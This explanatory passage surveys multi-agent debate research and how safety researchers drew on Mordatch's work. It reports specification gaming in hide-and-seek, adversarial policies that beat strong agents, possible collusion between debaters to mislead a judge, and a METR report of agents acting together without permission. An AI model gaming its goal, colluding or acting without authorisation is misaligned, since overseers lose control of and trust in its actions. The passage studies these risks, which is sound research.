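Majority voting is the obvious rival because it uses several copies without any discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two on seven tests. These are their results, in per cent correct, for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with two rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers:

| Test | Single copy | Majority vote | Debate |
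|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Completing a description | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Judging which reply is better | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |

Voting had the highest average score, and longer debates did worse. Voting's lead here came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, debate was level or ahead by at most 2.7 points. Voting's lead was broader with a second model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It led on five of the seven tests and averaged 72.4%, against 69.3% for debate and 62.0% for a single copy. With a larger Qwen model, voting and debate were almost equal on the two tests that Choi and colleagues tried.

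They also offered a mathematical explanation. A copy's belief can be pictured as an urn of 10 balls, 6 of which represent the right answer, so the copy answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from copies with the same beliefs and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes 9 balls out of 15, still 60%. A single debate may move the belief toward or away from the right answer, but the expected belief never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

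The proof assumes that copies count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so it cannot show that arguments are useless. Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. When Choi and colleagues told copies to keep any answer that matched the majority, debate with the first Qwen model improved to 76.3%, still slightly below voting.

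### When discussion helps and when it hurts

Debate can make good initial answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating than if they had voted at the start. On MMLU, seven did worse, and a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. But six groups improved on school mathematics.

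Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no other member of the group agreed with them. Telling the models that they would score points only for correct answers did not fix this. Wynn and colleagues concluded that models tend to agree rather than challenge bad reasoning, although the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks.

The strongest evidence for debate comes from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy who may do either. With four characters, the group solved 17.3% of the puzzles in a vote before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the urn model. Debate may help here because a model can check an argument about such a puzzle step by step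 even if it could not have found the argument itself.

Some of that gain may have other causes. Discussing every character in turn gave the models far more opportunity to reason than the initial vote did, and a stronger model could break ties at the end. Majority pressure also remained strong. When the majority was wrong, the best model reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, and one of the weakest only 3.6%.

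To make the comparison fairer, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave a single answer, a vote among three answers and a two-model debate the same limit of 960 generated tokens, or pieces of words. No method was best in every test. On questions that require several facts, debate scored higher than voting with Llama (43.7% against 40.3%) but lower with Ministral (47.0% against 49.0%). On school mathematics with Llama, debate scored 60.7% and voting 83.3%. Each debater had just 192 tokens for its first answer, which may be too few for worked arithmetic.

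Choosing the right method for each question would have added about 14 points on the multi-fact questions, so debate solves some problems that the other methods miss, but it is hard to know which ones in advance. When Llama's three sampled answers all differed, debate corrected its answers to 16 of 74 questions and spoiled 2. When they were unanimous, debate spoiled 18 of 127. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable sign that a debate will do little harm, but a model can also be unanimous and wrong, and a vote can't reveal that error.

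More recent models may have the opposite problem and hardly change their answers at all. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups that included GPT-5.6 models discussed 50 opinion questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but their final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. A lively exchange is therefore poor evidence that any model has changed its position. Because opinion questions have no correct answers, the study doesn't test whether debate improves accuracy.

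### Training the copies apart

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what they can learn from one another. Vighnesh Subramaniam, Du, Mordatch and others addressed this in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), which appeared before the criticisms by Choi and Wynn. They started with identical copies and trained each one on a different set of answers from debates among the copies. Some copies specialised in writing first answers and others in criticising and revising. The team reported that this kept the copies' reasoning diverse and let the group keep improving for more rounds of training than a single model trained on its own output.

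Wynn and colleagues say the method does better on reasoning tests than earlier forms of debate that involved no training. They ran their experiments on ordinary models without this training, so the drops in accuracy they found don't count directly against it. Specialised training does lose one advantage of the original procedure, which anyone could use with an existing model just by changing the prompt.

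## How AI safety researchers used this work

Safety researchers have used Mordatch's work most directly through a set of simulated wrestling and football games. He built them with Trapit Bansal, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Ilya Sutskever for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018). They released the trained players with the code, so other researchers could study strong players without training their own.

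### Winning by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used these players as the victims of its attacks. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning had altered an agent's input, for example by changing pixels in an image. A pedestrian can't edit what a self-driving car's camera records, but can choose how to move in front of it. The team, which included Stuart Russell, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked whether odd behaviour alone could defeat a strong agent.

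They kept each victim fixed, as a company might freeze a system after testing it, and trained an opponent against it. A fixed victim is part of the environment, so training the attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker had no access to the inside of the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had.

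In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, though it never stood up or touched the runner. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but beat the adversarial one 99% of the time. This showed that the adversarial blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw.

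Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against it. In a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50%. The attack also worked better against some victims than others. In humanoid sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe and so give an attacker less to manipulate.

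Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it. They concluded that agents trained by self-play can look strong and still have serious weaknesses that are hard to find.

They took a tool from Mordatch and his co-authors and used it to criticise the training method behind it. Another set of strong, freely available players would probably have served the 2019 study equally well. Their acknowledgements thank several safety researchers but not Mordatch. Later work on such attacks soon moved beyond his games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and others won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any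 human. Their adversary, too, was a poor Go player. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several papers on adversarial policies, including one that offers a provable defence.

### Learning that takes the opponent's learning into account

Safety researchers took an argument from another joint paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method called LOLA. Jakob Foerster and Richard Chen contributed equally, and Mordatch is the last author. The paper warns that failing to develop learning methods that lead artificial agents to reciprocate "would lead to disastrous outcomes". This is the closest that the joint papers described so far come to a statement about AI risk.

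Their main test was the prisoner's dilemma, with these rewards for the agent and its opponent:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had −1. Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player can use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move.

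An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent maximises its return after the opponent's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change that an ordinary learner in the opponent's place would make to increase its own return. This change depends on θ₁, because what the opponent learns depends on how the agent treats it. For small steps, the objective is approximately

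V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the opponent's policy affect the agent's return, so the second term is large when the opponent is about to learn something that helps the agent. If the agent tends to copy its opponent's last move, the opponent earns more by cooperating and learns to do so, which benefits the agent. A LOLA agent takes this benefit into account and so has a reason to copy more consistently, whereas an ordinary learner ignores it and learns to defect.

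Over 50 training runs, the rate of tit-for-tat was 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners. The average reward per round was −1.06 for LOLA agents, close to the reward for full cooperation, and −1.98 for ordinary learners. These agents could calculate their returns exactly, and the LOLA agents' rate of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% when they had to estimate their returns from play. In a harder game, a player lost two points whenever its opponent took a coin of the player's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour.

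LOLA agents are self-interested. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, who averaged −1.99, but the LOLA agent, which was shaping its opponent's learning, gained more. An agent that can steer what others learn could also use that ability to exploit them.

Machine-learning researchers built on the idea, which became known as opponent shaping. *LOQA* (2024) credits LOLA with introducing it, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can learn policies that are best for the group. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner even when the opponent is also using LOLA. Such agents can behave "arrogantly", because each expects to shape the other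 without having to adapt in return.

### The cooperative AI agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. Unlike alignment research, cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given and looks for ways to make them all better off. Whether LOLA influenced safety research therefore depends partly on whether cooperation between well-aligned systems counts as a safety problem.

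The agenda cites three of Mordatch's papers among several hundred works. It cites LOLA in a passage on agents that learn to teach. A teacher gets feedback on a lesson only after the student has learned, and Dafoe and colleagues name LOLA's type of gradient calculation as one possible solution to this delay. The agenda cites hide-and-seek in a footnote on progress in games between two teams. The third paper, by Maruan Al-Shedivat, Mordatch and others, is about adapting to changing opponents and appears in a list of research on how agents learn to interact. The agenda doesn't cite MADDPG or *Emergent Complexity*.

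LOLA made a small contribution to this agenda. Dafoe and colleagues' main argument was that reinforcement learning concentrated too much on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. About 10% to 15% of the multi-agent papers that machine-learning researchers cited dealt with such conflicts, compared with 2% for economists. They wanted more research on situations with mixed motives, like the prisoner's dilemma. Mordatch's work on hide-and-seek, which gave the two teams opposite scores, was closer to the kind of research they wanted to see less of.

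The agenda also cites later work that two of Mordatch's collaborators did without him. In 2020, Baker wrote a paper alone on how agents learn to reciprocate and form teams, and Lowe and others wrote one on using people's judgements to train a model to write summaries.

### Hide-and-seek as an example of specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal but not its intent. In a well-known case that OpenAI described in 2016, a boat-racing agent circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. The hiders who walled in the seekers before the game began fit this definition well. Box surfing fits it less well, because the seekers were supposed to find the hiders by any means the simulator allowed.

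Hide-and-seek would fit in lists of learning systems finding undesired solutions, like the one kept by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, but it is unconfirmed whether any of these lists include it. When Dafoe and colleagues mention that learning systems often find such solutions, they cite a 2020 article on specification gaming by Krakovna and others, not the hide-and-seek paper. Safety researchers already knew about the boat race and similar cases by 2019, so hide-and-seek could at most have given them another vivid example of the problem.

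### DeepMind's parallel research

The cooperative AI agenda had eight authors, seven of whom worked at DeepMind, which had its own tradition of multi-agent research. In February 2017, seven months before LOLA, Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind published a study of social dilemmas in simple video games. In one game, agents gathered apples and could temporarily remove a rival with a beam, which they learned to do more often when apples were scarce. Foerster and colleagues cite this study as a rare exception in a field that mostly examined pure cooperation or pure competition.

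Leibo and others also published a paper on autocurricula in March 2019, six months before the hide-and-seek paper. Dafoe and colleagues cite it when they argue that competition between groups provides a steady supply of new lessons. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), with Leibo as last author, extended the argument in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They think progress in AI increasingly depends on producing new data, and that interacting agents can do this.

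Mordatch joined this line of work by co-authoring Melting Pot, a set of tests that Leibo and others released in 2021. Researchers train agents together in a game, then place them with partners or rivals they have not trained with. The first release had more than 80 tests, on topics including social dilemmas and shared resources. Agents that did well with their training partners often did worse with unfamiliar ones. The project followed from Leibo's earlier research at least as naturally as from Mordatch's, and Mordatch is in the middle of its author list.

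### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) brought many of these researchers together. It describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It argues that aligning each agent with its user is not enough, because users' interests can clash. The same concern about self-interested agents motivated LOLA.

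The report by Hammond and colleagues cites Melting Pot when explaining that agents deployed by different people may never have trained together and will have to cope with unfamiliar partners. In an experiment that illustrates this problem, they trained one language model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The report also recommends testing agents against diverse partners, which Melting Pot was designed to do.

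The report is connected to Mordatch's work more strongly through people than through this citation. Foerster and Leibo are among its major contributors, and Gleave and Michael Dennis, who are listed first on *Adversarial Policies*, are advisers. Mordatch isn't an author. His ideas could have reached the report through Foerster, but Foerster had worked on multi-agent learning before LOLA.

Concern about groups of agents has since become common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats multi-agent risks as a separate category. One expert suspected that people might lose control because millions of interacting agents would behave in unforeseen ways. Another comment described such interactions mainly as a catalyst for other risks. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had acted together without permission,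 though nothing suggests that their behaviour came from Mordatch's experiments.

### Two kinds of debate

Safety debate is five years older than the multiagent debate that Du, Mordatch and others proposed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, introduced it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose an AI system says that a company's thousand pages of accounts contain no hidden debt. A judge can't check every page, but if a second system points to a suspicious loan on page 412, the judge needs to read only that page. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lies would usually be easier to expose than to defend, so that honesty would be the best way to win.

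The researchers tried a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate.

| | Safety debate (2018) | Multiagent debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people supervise capable AI systems | Make a language model's answers more accurate |
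| Roles | Two opponents defend different answers | Several copies compare answers and revise them |
| Judge | A person, or a model standing in for one | None |
| Desired result | The honest side wins | The copies agree on the right answer |

Hammond and colleagues list safety debate among several safety proposals that depend on more than one agent, and they name collusion as a danger for such adversarial schemes. If both debaters had some goal besides winning, they might cooperate to mislead the judge. Their report also cites "Du et al., 2023" in a passage on working out which agent deserves credit for a result, so this is probably not the debate paper.

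Du, Mordatch and their co-authors cite Irving's 2018 paper on safety debate as the work most similar to their own, and note that in Irving's version humans make the final judgement. If one kind of debate influenced the other, safety research influenced Mordatch and Du.
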